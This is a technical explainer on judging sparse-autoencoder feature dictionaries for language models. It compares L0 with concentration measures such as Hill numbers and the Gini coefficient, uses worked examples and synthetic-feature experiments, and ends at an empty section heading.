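# Counting active latents versus measuring where the effect lies: how to judge learned feature dictionaries

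## What a feature dictionary is and why its active features are counted

A language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. Each layer updates this vector, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. A feature dictionary is a large set of directions in the space of these vectors, learned from data so that each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a plural subject. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and judge it by how closely the weighted sum matches the original vector and by L0, the average number of directions used per token.

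L0 counts every active entry equally, even those that barely affect the model's output. It is therefore not obvious that a lower L0 makes a model easier to understand.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of a network's activation vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to interpret even though they are the obvious thing to inspect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns very little about the text.

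The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap somewhat. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up a little of it.

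Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that tiny networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare, even though the features then interfere with one another. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

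Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and both are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout estimates f₁ as the positive part of h and f₂ as the positive part of −h. This works unless both features are present, when h is 0 and the readout misses both. At p = 0.01, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout captures only half, however rare the features are.

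A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. The premise that neurons are a poor unit of analysis is also disputed, as the title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows. Dictionary learning assumes that the meaningful directions need not line up with the neurons and therefore have to be searched for.

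### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector **x** with n entries and describes it with M numbers, where M is much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 for a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on activations from GPT-4. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the two steps are:

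$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The encoder multiplies **x** by a matrix and adds a bias to get one number per dictionary entry, called the pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of these to zero. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is how strongly entry i is active on this token. The decoder multiplies each active value by that entry's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The distance between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and **x** is the reconstruction error.

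Shi and colleagues call the entries latents rather than features because the question is whether an entry corresponds to anything the network itself uses.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the reconstruction error over a very large number of activations. The dictionary also needs a way to keep most latents at zero, and three designs are common.

The original recipe uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

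$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

A larger λ produces more zeros but worsens the reconstruction. The penalty is on the total activation rather than the number of active latents because the count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. Penalizing the total also causes shrinkage, since training can lower the penalty by making every active value slightly too small without setting any of them to zero.

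TopK, the design Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage a penalty causes, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. But every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a key term in a technical argument. Gao and colleagues suspect a fixed number is not the best choice.

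JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the actual number of active latents. That number gives no gradient for θ, so they estimate one from the pre-activations in a narrow window around θ.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations 4.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.2, and only the first two reflect features present in the input. ReLU leaves three latents active, including the spurious one at 0.3. Lowering every bias by 0.5 removes the spurious one but also reduces the first two to 3.5 and 0.4. TopK with k = 2, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, keeps 4.0 and 0.9 unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

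### L0 and the reconstruction-sparsity plot

For one token, L0 is the number of latents with non-zero activation, written $\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_0$. Papers normally report the mean over many tokens. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes L0 as the most direct measure of sparsity.

L0 is of little use alone, since a dictionary with every latent switched off gets the best possible score, zero. So researchers plot it against reconstruction error. They fix the dictionary size, train the same design with several values of λ or k, and plot each trained dictionary as a point, with mean L0 on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows either the squared error, scaled so that always guessing the average activation scores 1, or the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Each design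 traces a curve, and a lower curve is better. By this test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better, on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from the company's interpretability team, includes figures for a four-layer model that show the trade-off. Each row is for a separate dictionary of 131,072 latents. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that the replacement does not harm the model's predictions.

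| Penalty λ | Mean L0 | Scaled squared error | Share of prediction loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

Going from about 82 active latents to about 9 multiplies the error by 2.7. The table doesn't show which of the three dictionaries a person would understand best.

The same notes warn that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the total activation by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%, which would normally pass for a large gain in sparsity.

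Gao and colleagues raise a more basic problem with the example of an infinitely wide dictionary that has one latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible position on the plot, but it would have no structure. Real dictionaries are nowhere near this limit, but the example shows that a good position on the plot doesn't prove a dictionary is interpretable.

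### Why researchers wanted a low count

One reason is that they expected sparse codes to recover the network's real features. Recovering M latent values from n numbers, with M larger than n, is normally impossible because infinitely many combinations fit. But if most of the values are zero, the right combination can often be found, a result from compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues add an older hypothesis that most of the world's natural variables are absent at any given moment. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of their training tokens. By this argument, a sparse dictionary has a better chance of matching what the network represents. But the argument favours an L0 that matches the number of features present, which may not be the lowest L0 that training can reach.

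The other reason to count active latents is that an explanation must be short enough for a person to use. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this requirement cognitive accessibility and treat it as independent of whether the latents are correct. They imagine a dictionary in which every latent matches exactly one concept but thousands are active on each input. Each term would make sense, but nobody could use an explanation that long. This is a good reason to want short explanations, but it supports a low L0 only if the reader has to go through every active latent.

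### Fifty active latents, three that matter

Suppose a model has processed "The capital of France is", and fifty latents from one dictionary are active on the last token. Together they add 10 units to the model's score for "Paris". Three of them contribute 5, 3 and 1.5 units, and the other 47 contribute the remaining 0.5 in total. A second dictionary has twenty active latents on the same token, and each contributes 0.5 units.

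The rival dictionary is sparser by L0, with 20 active latents against 50. But to account for 95% of the score, a person has to read nineteen latents in the rival and only three in the fifty-latent dictionary. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show whether trained dictionaries look like this.

"Functional concentration" is a convenient name for the degree to which a few latents account for most of the effect on a chosen output. It has no single agreed definition, and different formulas give higher scores to different patterns. It also depends on which output is chosen. The 47 latents that contribute little to "Paris" may be important for another word, or for a token three sentences later. Someone who wants to know everything the model represents about the sentence, rather than why it outputs "Paris", may need all fifty.

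A latent can also activate strongly but have little effect, because it may write in a direction that later layers barely use. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. Across the SAEs they evaluated, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. That is a large share for ten latents, but it doesn't show how concentrated the effect is.

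Ablation is one of two basic tools for measuring a latent's effect. Researchers set the latent to zero, or to a reference value such as its activation on a contrasting input, then run the rest of the model and record the change in output. When Bricken and colleagues zeroed a latent for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

Attribution estimates the same change without rerunning the model for each latent. It multiplies the change in the latent's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to identify which latents push a model towards "is" or "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers". Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every latent, but these are linear approximations and can be wrong where the model's response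 is nonlinear.

### Concentration across latents and across outputs

Published metrics measure concentration either across latents or across outputs, and their names don't always make clear which. The difference is easier to see in a table with a row for each active latent and a column for each token in the vocabulary, where each cell holds that latent's effect on that token's score. Concentration across latents is measured within a column, and it is high if a few latents account for most of the increase in the score for a token such as "Paris". Concentration across outputs is measured within a row, and it is high if a latent affects only a handful of tokens rather than slightly changing scores across the whole vocabulary.

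Gao and colleagues' "ablation sparsity" measures how focused a latent's effects are, although the name could suggest a count of active latents. They ablated latents one at a time in GPT-2 small, recorded the change in every vocabulary token's score over 16 positions, and computed an effective number of affected tokens. A latent's effects were much more focused than those of a raw coordinate of the activation vector. The effective number was 10–14% of the maximum for latents. For coordinates it was 60%, about what a random vector would give.

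We can't infer from that how many latents contribute to a given prediction. Fifty latents could each promote "Paris" and no other word, so that the effect is fully concentrated across outputs but not at all across latents. Or three latents could produce the whole prediction while each also affects thousands of other tokens.

Even this score did not vary with L0 as expected. Dictionaries with more active latents had more focused effects, until the trend reversed at 512 active latents in a 768-dimensional space. Selecting for the lowest L0 would therefore have favored latents with more diffuse effects.

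### Representations and actions

In April 2024 Chris Olah and three colleagues at Anthropic wrote that features have a dual nature, as representations of the input and as actions that affect the output. Both should be sparse, meaning that few features should be needed to represent an input and few should influence the output. Ordinary dictionary learning deals only with representation, since it uses activations and ignores gradients and weights. Bricken and colleagues had already noted this omission and used it to test their results. Because training did not use a latent's downstream effects, those effects could serve as an independent check.

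L0 counts every active latent, whatever its effect downstream, so it measures only the representation half. Olah and colleagues sketched a training penalty meant to cover the action half too. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) later built gradients into the SAE's activation function with a similar aim.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary latents affect the output. In the same April notes, Jack Lindsey reports zeroing or doubling the activation of one latent at a time in a four-layer model, then comparing the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from control perturbations. The latents' directions had more influence than expected by chance. The results are preliminary, and because they are averages, a few latents could account for most of the influence.

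A single latent can also fill one of the two roles well and the other badly: it can be easy to label from the text that activates it but poor for steering the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) takes the tokens that a latent's direction most directly promotes and computes two scores. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent activates, and the output score measures how well they match the change in the model's output when a researcher intervenes on the latent. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept in question. The experiments used Gemma 2 models and one latent at a time, so they don't show how much each latent active on a token contributes to the effect.

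## How to measure concentration: the formulas and what they reward

To measure how concentrated an effect is, a researcher gives each latent a non-negative weight, such as the size of its effect on the score for "Paris", then uses a formula to turn the weights into one number. The choice of formula can decide which of two dictionaries looks better.

In another invented example, dictionary A has ten active latents on a token, with absolute effects on the chosen output of 50, 30, 10, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Dictionary B has six active latents, each with an effect of about 16.7. Both sets of effects add up to 100.

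### Counts and cutoffs

L0 is 10 for A and 6 for B. A's L0 includes its tenth latent, which is active but has no effect, so a count of non-zero effects would give 9 for A.

The simplest fix is to count only the latents above a threshold. Zhang and Wang count a latent as active if its activation exceeds 0.00001, which removes values that are effectively zero. A higher threshold also removes weak latents, but then the count depends heavily on the threshold chosen. A has nine effects above 0.5, five above 1.5 and three above 5. At a threshold of 20, A has two and B has none, even though B's latents have the same total effect. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), a study of fifteen formulas from signal processing, Hurley and Rickard object to threshold counts for this reason. They also consider plain L0 unsuitable for noisy data, because it counts a tiny value the same as a large one.

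A mass count sets the cutoff on the total instead. Write $w_i$ for the weight of latent i and $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$ for its share of the total. Sort the shares from largest to smallest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the largest, and add them up until they reach a chosen share s:

$$m_s = \min\{k : p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(k)} \ge s\}$$

Reaching 90% of the effect takes three latents in A and all six in B. The top-k share uses the same running total but fixes the number of latents. The top three account for 90% of the effect in A and 50% in B.

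Zhang and Wang report mass counts at 75% and 95%, which they call effective sparsity. Their weights are activations. For an input x, with $|f|_{(i)}$ as the i-th largest absolute activation, they compute

$$\text{effective active}_s(x) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |f|_{(i)}(x)}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|} \ge s\right\}, \qquad s \in \{0.75,\ 0.95\}$$

and average the result over inputs. If the numbers for A and B were activations, A would score 2 and B would score 5 at 75%. At 95% the scores would be 5 and 6. A's advantage shrinks as the required share rises, and above 97% it reverses: reaching 99% takes eight latents in A and only six in B. Someone who needs to account for nearly everything is better off with B, as L0 suggests.

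Mass counts can also change after a tiny shift in effect and stay the same after a large one. A's top three latents reach exactly 90%, so moving 0.1 units from the third latent to the fourth raises the count from 3 to 4. Replacing 50, 30 and 10 with three equal effects of 30 leaves the count at 3.

### Effective numbers

An effective number avoids the cutoff. It is the number of equally important latents that would be as concentrated as the unequal ones observed. Ecologists developed the idea because a species count doesn't show when almost every tree in a forest is an oak. Hill (1973) showed in *Diversity and evenness* that three common measures of diversity belong to one continuous family and differ only in how much weight they give rarer species.

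In the notation of Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, the Hill number of order q is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The formula breaks down at q = 1 and q = ∞, where D takes its limiting value. Four orders matter for latents:

$$D_0 = \text{number of non-zero shares}, \qquad D_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{1}{\max_i p_i}$$

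$D_0$ is L0, provided that every active latent has a non-zero weight. $D_1$ is the exponential of Shannon's entropy. $D_2$ is the quantity that interpretability papers write as (L1/L2)², where L1 is the sum of the weights and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

For A, $D_2$ is 10,000 / 3,524, or about 2.8. Leinster's probabilistic interpretation of $D_2$ also applies to latents. If we draw two units of effect at random, with replacement, the chance that both come from the same latent is 35% in A and 17% in B. $D_2$ is the expected number of pairs we must draw to get a match.

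| Measure | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 10 | 6 |
| Mass count at 90% | 3 | 6 |
| Exponential of entropy ($D_1$) | 3.8 | 6 |
| (L1/L2)² ($D_2$) | 2.8 | 6 |
| 1 / largest share ($D_\infty$) | 2 | 6 |

L0 ranks B as sparser, while every other measure in the table favors A.

The Hill numbers always fall, or stay level, as the order rises. To see why, take 1/p for each latent, which Leinster calls the rarity when the items are species. In A the rarities run from 2 for the largest latent to 100 for each of the one-unit latents. Every Hill number is an average of the rarities, weighted by the shares, and only the kind of average changes:

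- Order 0 is the arithmetic mean. Each latent adds $p_i \times 1/p_i = 1$, so the result is simply the count, 9.
- Order 1 is the geometric mean, 3.8.
- Order 2 is the harmonic mean, 2.8.
- Order infinity is the smallest rarity, 2.

For positive numbers, the arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean, which is at least the harmonic mean, which is at least the smallest number. So $D_0 \ge D_1 \ge D_2 \ge D_\infty$. *Beyond species-area curves* (2026) credits Hill with deriving the order of the first three from the inequality between the means. All four values are equal only when every non-zero share is the same, as in B.

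Diversity can differ greatly between orders. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of individual great apes are humans, so Leinster gives a diversity of 8 at order 0 and almost exactly 1 at nearly every other order.

Order 0 is also the only one of the four that jumps when a weight rises from zero to a tiny positive value. A new latent with a share of 0.0001 adds 1 to $D_0$ and barely changes the others. This may partly explain the unstable L0 in Anthropic's notes.

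No single order is correct. Leinster warns that a scientist with many measures may choose, consciously or not, the one that best supports the desired conclusion. Plotting $D_q$ against q avoids this by showing every order at once. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the order chosen. The curves for A and B cross near q = 0.4, so A looks less concentrated below that and more concentrated above it. Crossings are common in real data. Leinster cites a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, in which the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

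### The Gini coefficient and the tests for sparsity measures

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is 0 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one of many latents has all the weight. For N latents, with the shares now sorted from smallest to largest, Hurley and Rickard write it as

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

Over their active latents, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.

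Hurley and Rickard compare their fifteen measures by six criteria. They take the first four from economic work on inequality:

- Robin Hood: moving weight from a larger latent to a smaller one, without reversing their order, should lower concentration.
- Scaling: multiplying every weight by the same factor should change nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every weight should lower concentration, unless all the weights are equal.
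- Cloning: adding an identical second copy of the whole list should change nothing.
- Bill Gates: once a weight is large enough, increasing it further should raise concentration.
- Babies: adding a latent with zero weight should raise concentration.

Only the Gini coefficient meets all six criteria. L0 meets Scaling and Babies. It fails Robin Hood, for example, because weights of 5, 3 and 1 give the same count as weights of 4, 3 and 2.

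In their table, L2/L1 meets Robin Hood, Scaling and Bill Gates but fails Rising Tide. This measure ranks lists of weights exactly as (L1/L2)² does. The Rising Tide failure appears to be a mistake. Their own test raises the weights 1, 3 and 5 to 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, and L2/L1 falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires. The Hoyer measure, which is a rescaled L2/L1 when the number of weights is fixed, passes Rising Tide in the same table. With the correction, $D_2$, like $D_1$, meets four criteria and fails Cloning and Babies.

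Those two failures are a good thing for someone who wants to know how many latents to read. Duplicating A's list gives twenty active latents, and a reader needs six rather than three to cover 90% of the effect. The Hill numbers also double, but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.71. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning arguable for some applications.

The Babies criterion creates a different problem by making the Gini coefficient depend on how many inactive latents are in the list. Over a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents, A scores 0.9998 and B scores 0.9996, so the two look almost identical. Multiplying 1 − G by N removes this dependence and gives 2.9 for A and 6 for B, close to the values of $D_2$.

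To interpret a Gini coefficient or an entropy, the reader also needs to know which list of values it summarizes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies both to the scores that one latent's direction gives to vocabulary tokens, which measures concentration across outputs. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses the same two statistics to describe how training uses the whole dictionary. In that case an even spread is desirable because it means that few latents have permanently stopped activating.

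Liu and Deng's entropy also differs from $D_1$ because it converts scores to shares with a softmax, which exponentiates each score before dividing by the total. Scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, but doubling them to 4 and 2 gives 88% and 12%. The entropy therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as their proportions, so it fails the Scaling criterion. Liu and Deng limit the problem by normalizing each latent's direction first, so that its length has no effect.

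### What the weights stand for

The cheapest weight is the activation itself. Zhang and Wang's dominance is the share $p_i$ with activations as weights:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They describe effective sparsity, which uses the same weights, as the number of latents that contribute to the reconstruction. But a latent adds $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction, so its contribution depends on both its activation and the length of its direction.

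Multiplying a latent's activation by a positive number c and dividing its direction by c changes the activation shares but not the product $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so everything the model computes from the reconstruction stays the same. In a ReLU dictionary, this only requires multiplying the latent's encoder weights and bias by c. For example, if two latents have activations of 4 and 1 and directions of length 1, the first has 80% of the activation and (L1/L2)² is about 1.5. Rescaling the second latent with c = 4 makes both activations 4, so the shares are equal and (L1/L2)² is 2.

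Attribution does not have this problem. Let y be the chosen output and $\mathbf{g}$ its gradient with respect to the reconstruction. The gradient with respect to the latent's activation is $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, so activation times gradient is

$$a_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) = (c f_i)\left(\mathbf{g}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{c}\right)$$

and c cancels. Ablation to zero passes the test too, because it removes the same vector $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ either way. So does L0, since rescaling can't turn a zero into a non-zero value, although a count above a fixed activation threshold fails.

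One easy way to correct activation shares is to multiply each activation by the length of its direction. Another is to keep all directions the same length, as Chaudhry and colleagues do by renormalizing them after every training step. An L1 penalty requires some such rule anyway, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions. Even then, the weight measures how much a latent writes, not whether later layers use what it writes.

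Attribution and ablation come closer to that, but they require a chosen output and a reference value. With a reference $r_i$, the attribution becomes $(f_i - r_i)(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$. If the reference comes from a contrasting prompt, any latent that is equally active on both prompts gets a weight of zero. For example, if the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", a latent for capital cities would drop out, even if it is necessary for the answer "Paris". Concentration is then measured only over the latents whose activations differ between the prompts, which may be far fewer than those needed to produce the answer.

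All these weights leave out the reconstruction error. The ablations in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) keep the error term fixed, which isolates the latent's own contribution, but the error can also affect the output. If A's latents contribute 100 units and the error contributes 50, the top three latents account for 60% of the total instead of 90%. A concentration score over latents doesn't include the error's effect, so it needs to be reported with the latents' share of the total effect.

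### Copies, signs and averages

Dictionaries sometimes contain near-duplicates, and effective numbers react strongly to them. Suppose training splits A's largest latent into two identical latents that always fire together, with an effect of 25 each. The dictionary expresses exactly what it did before, but the scores change:

| Measure | Before the split | After the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 10 | 11 |
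| Mass count at 90% | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| (L1/L2)² | 2.8 | 4.4 |

L0 rises by 10% and (L1/L2)² by 55%. The reader has to look up two latents but still has only one thing to understand, so the 55% rise overstates the extra work.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on measuring diversity in science and machine learning, criticizes Hill numbers because they ignore similarity between items. It requires that merging two identical items leave the score unchanged. Leinster develops Hill numbers with this property. At order 2 the formula becomes

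$$D_2^Z = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i\,Z_{ij}\,p_j}$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones. Applied to the split version of A, this gives 2.8 again. The cost is another choice, since someone has to decide what makes two latents similar. Two latents may write nearly the same direction but respond to different text.

Zhang and Wang call this pattern "sharding" when the two latents also fire on largely separate inputs. In their example, training splits a color direction among several latents, each of which fires only when some unrelated condition is also met, such as a particular grammatical role. Usually only one of these latents is active on a given token, so the duplication doesn't show up in L0, an effective number, or any other per-token measure. Detecting it requires pooling many tokens.

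The formulas also need non-negative weights, but real effects can be negative. Suppose three latents change the score for "Paris" by +60, −55 and +5, for a net change of 10. Dividing by the net change gives unusable "shares" of 600%, −550% and 50%. Taking absolute values gives an effective number of 2.2 at order 2, while dropping the negative effect gives 1.2. Liu and Deng's top-k share across vocabulary tokens also drops negative values, since it divides by the total of the positive scores only. Absolute values are safer for judging how many latents matter, because they keep the latent that opposes the answer. But they hide the fact that two large effects nearly cancel. Reporting the net change (10) next to the absolute total (120) would show this.

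When researchers average effects over prompts, the result depends on whether they take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose latent P has an effect of +10 on one prompt and −10 on another, while latent Q has an effect of +2 on both. Averaging the signed effects first gives 0 for P and 2 for Q, so Q appears to account for the whole effect. Taking absolute values first gives 10 for P and 2 for Q, so P accounts for 83% of the total. Averaging signed effects is useful for finding latents that consistently push in one direction, but it can give a weight near zero to a latent that matters on every prompt.

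Similarly, we can average either the scores or the weights over prompts. If each of ten prompts has a different latent that carries the whole effect, the effective number is 1 on every prompt, so its mean is 1. Averaging the weights first gives ten equal latents and an effective number of 10. The mean of 1 is the number of latents a person must read to explain one prediction, and 10 is the number needed to explain the task.

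*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses JumpReLU dictionaries with an L0 as close as possible to 100 at each layer, yet between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents get a non-zero attribution on a single example. This count is high because an example contains many tokens, the model has many layers, and any latent whose activation differs between the original and the altered input gets a score. The paper therefore selects a percentage of the latents scored on each example. One percent is about 107 latents at the low end of that range and 311 at the high end, so explanations selected with the same percentage vary in length.

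### A perfect score for an unreadable latent

The most serious objection to using concentration to measure interpretability is that a dictionary can get the best possible score and explain nothing. Every Hill number reaches its minimum of 1 when a single latent has all the weight, whether or not anyone can tell what that latent represents. For example, the infinitely wide dictionary that Gao and colleagues imagined has an L0 of 1, and its other Hill numbers are also 1 because they can't exceed L0.

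It is easy to construct a dictionary with a perfect concentration score for any one output. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the model's score for "Paris" on some prompt, we can point one latent's direction along $\mathbf{g}$ and make all the other directions perpendicular to it. Then $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is zero for every latent but the first, which gets the entire attribution. But that latent only represents "whatever raises the score for 'Paris'", which restates what needed explaining. Trained dictionaries have fixed directions and have to reconstruct activations on all kinds of text, so they can't do this for every output at once. A concentration score that covers many unrelated outputs is therefore harder to inflate than a score for one.

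This objection also applies to L0. It means that concentration can only measure how long an explanation has to be, and that someone must check separately whether the latents in it make sense. The weights are useful for that check. If nobody can interpret A's 50-unit latent, a reader who understands all the others can account for only half of the effect, whereas an uninterpretable one-unit latent leaves only 1% unexplained. An unweighted average counts both cases as one bad latent in ten. Zhang and Wang avoid this by scoring latents separately at different levels of dominance, and they find that the most dominant quarter is slightly harder to explain than the rest.

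## Synthetic data with known features: when a low count gives the wrong features

Gao and colleagues imagined an infinitely wide dictionary that has an L0 of 1 and explains nothing. Nobody could build it, because even approximating every possible vector in a 768-dimensional space to within 10% would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ latents. The example therefore doesn't show whether a low L0 does any harm in a dictionary of ordinary size.

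Nobody knows the right features for a trained language model, so researchers test SAEs on synthetic activation vectors built from features they choose. They pick a set of feature directions, decide at random which features are present in each example, and add up the directions of those features. After training an SAE on these vectors, they can compare its latents with the directions they chose. They also know the average number of features present per example, which is the true L0 of the data.

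### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) starts with five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. The SAE is a BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of examples, so its average L0 can be a fraction.

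With L0 set to 2, each latent matched one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct features, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any failure. Training moved away from the correct solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry contains a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

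A larger version has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned every feature when its L0 was 11, but when its L0 was 5, every latent contained a mixture of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the correct features and allowed it only five active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed latents. Anyone using a reconstruction-sparsity plot to choose between the two would therefore pick the SAE with the wrong features.

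### Why mixing reduces the error

Two features are enough to show the mechanism. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1 when present. $\mathbf{f}_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, and both occur together with probability $P_{12}$. The SAE may use only one latent per input. One latent points along $\mathbf{f}_2$, and the other points along

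$$\mathbf{l} = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

so that θ = 0 is the correct solution. (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a mixing coefficient, but an angle makes the algebra shorter.) There are three cases:

- If only $\mathbf{f}_1$ is present, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$.
- If only $\mathbf{f}_2$ is present, the other latent reconstructs it perfectly.
- If both are present, the input has a squared length of 2 and the latent $\mathbf{l}$ captures $(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$ of it, which leaves an error of $1 - \sin 2\theta$.

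The expected error is therefore

$$E(\theta) = P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At θ = 0 this equals $P_{12}$, because the SAE loses one feature every time the two occur together. Tilting the latent by a small angle θ adds about $P_1\theta^2$ to the error and removes about $2P_{12}\theta$. If the features ever occur together, the reduction is larger than the increase for a small enough angle, so the correct solution does not have the lowest error. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2P_{12}/P_1$. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example, both probabilities are 0.4, so the best angle is about 32 degrees, which reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.15. If the features occurred together only 1% of the time, the best angle would be about 1.4 degrees.

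They prove a similar result for any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE may use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

The proof predicts positive mixing between any two features that occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. But in the five-feature experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix at all, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. A likely reason for the difference is that the SAE in the proof has no biases. A trained decoder bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction, so the latents only have to correct for inputs where that feature is more or less common than average.

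### Too many active latents

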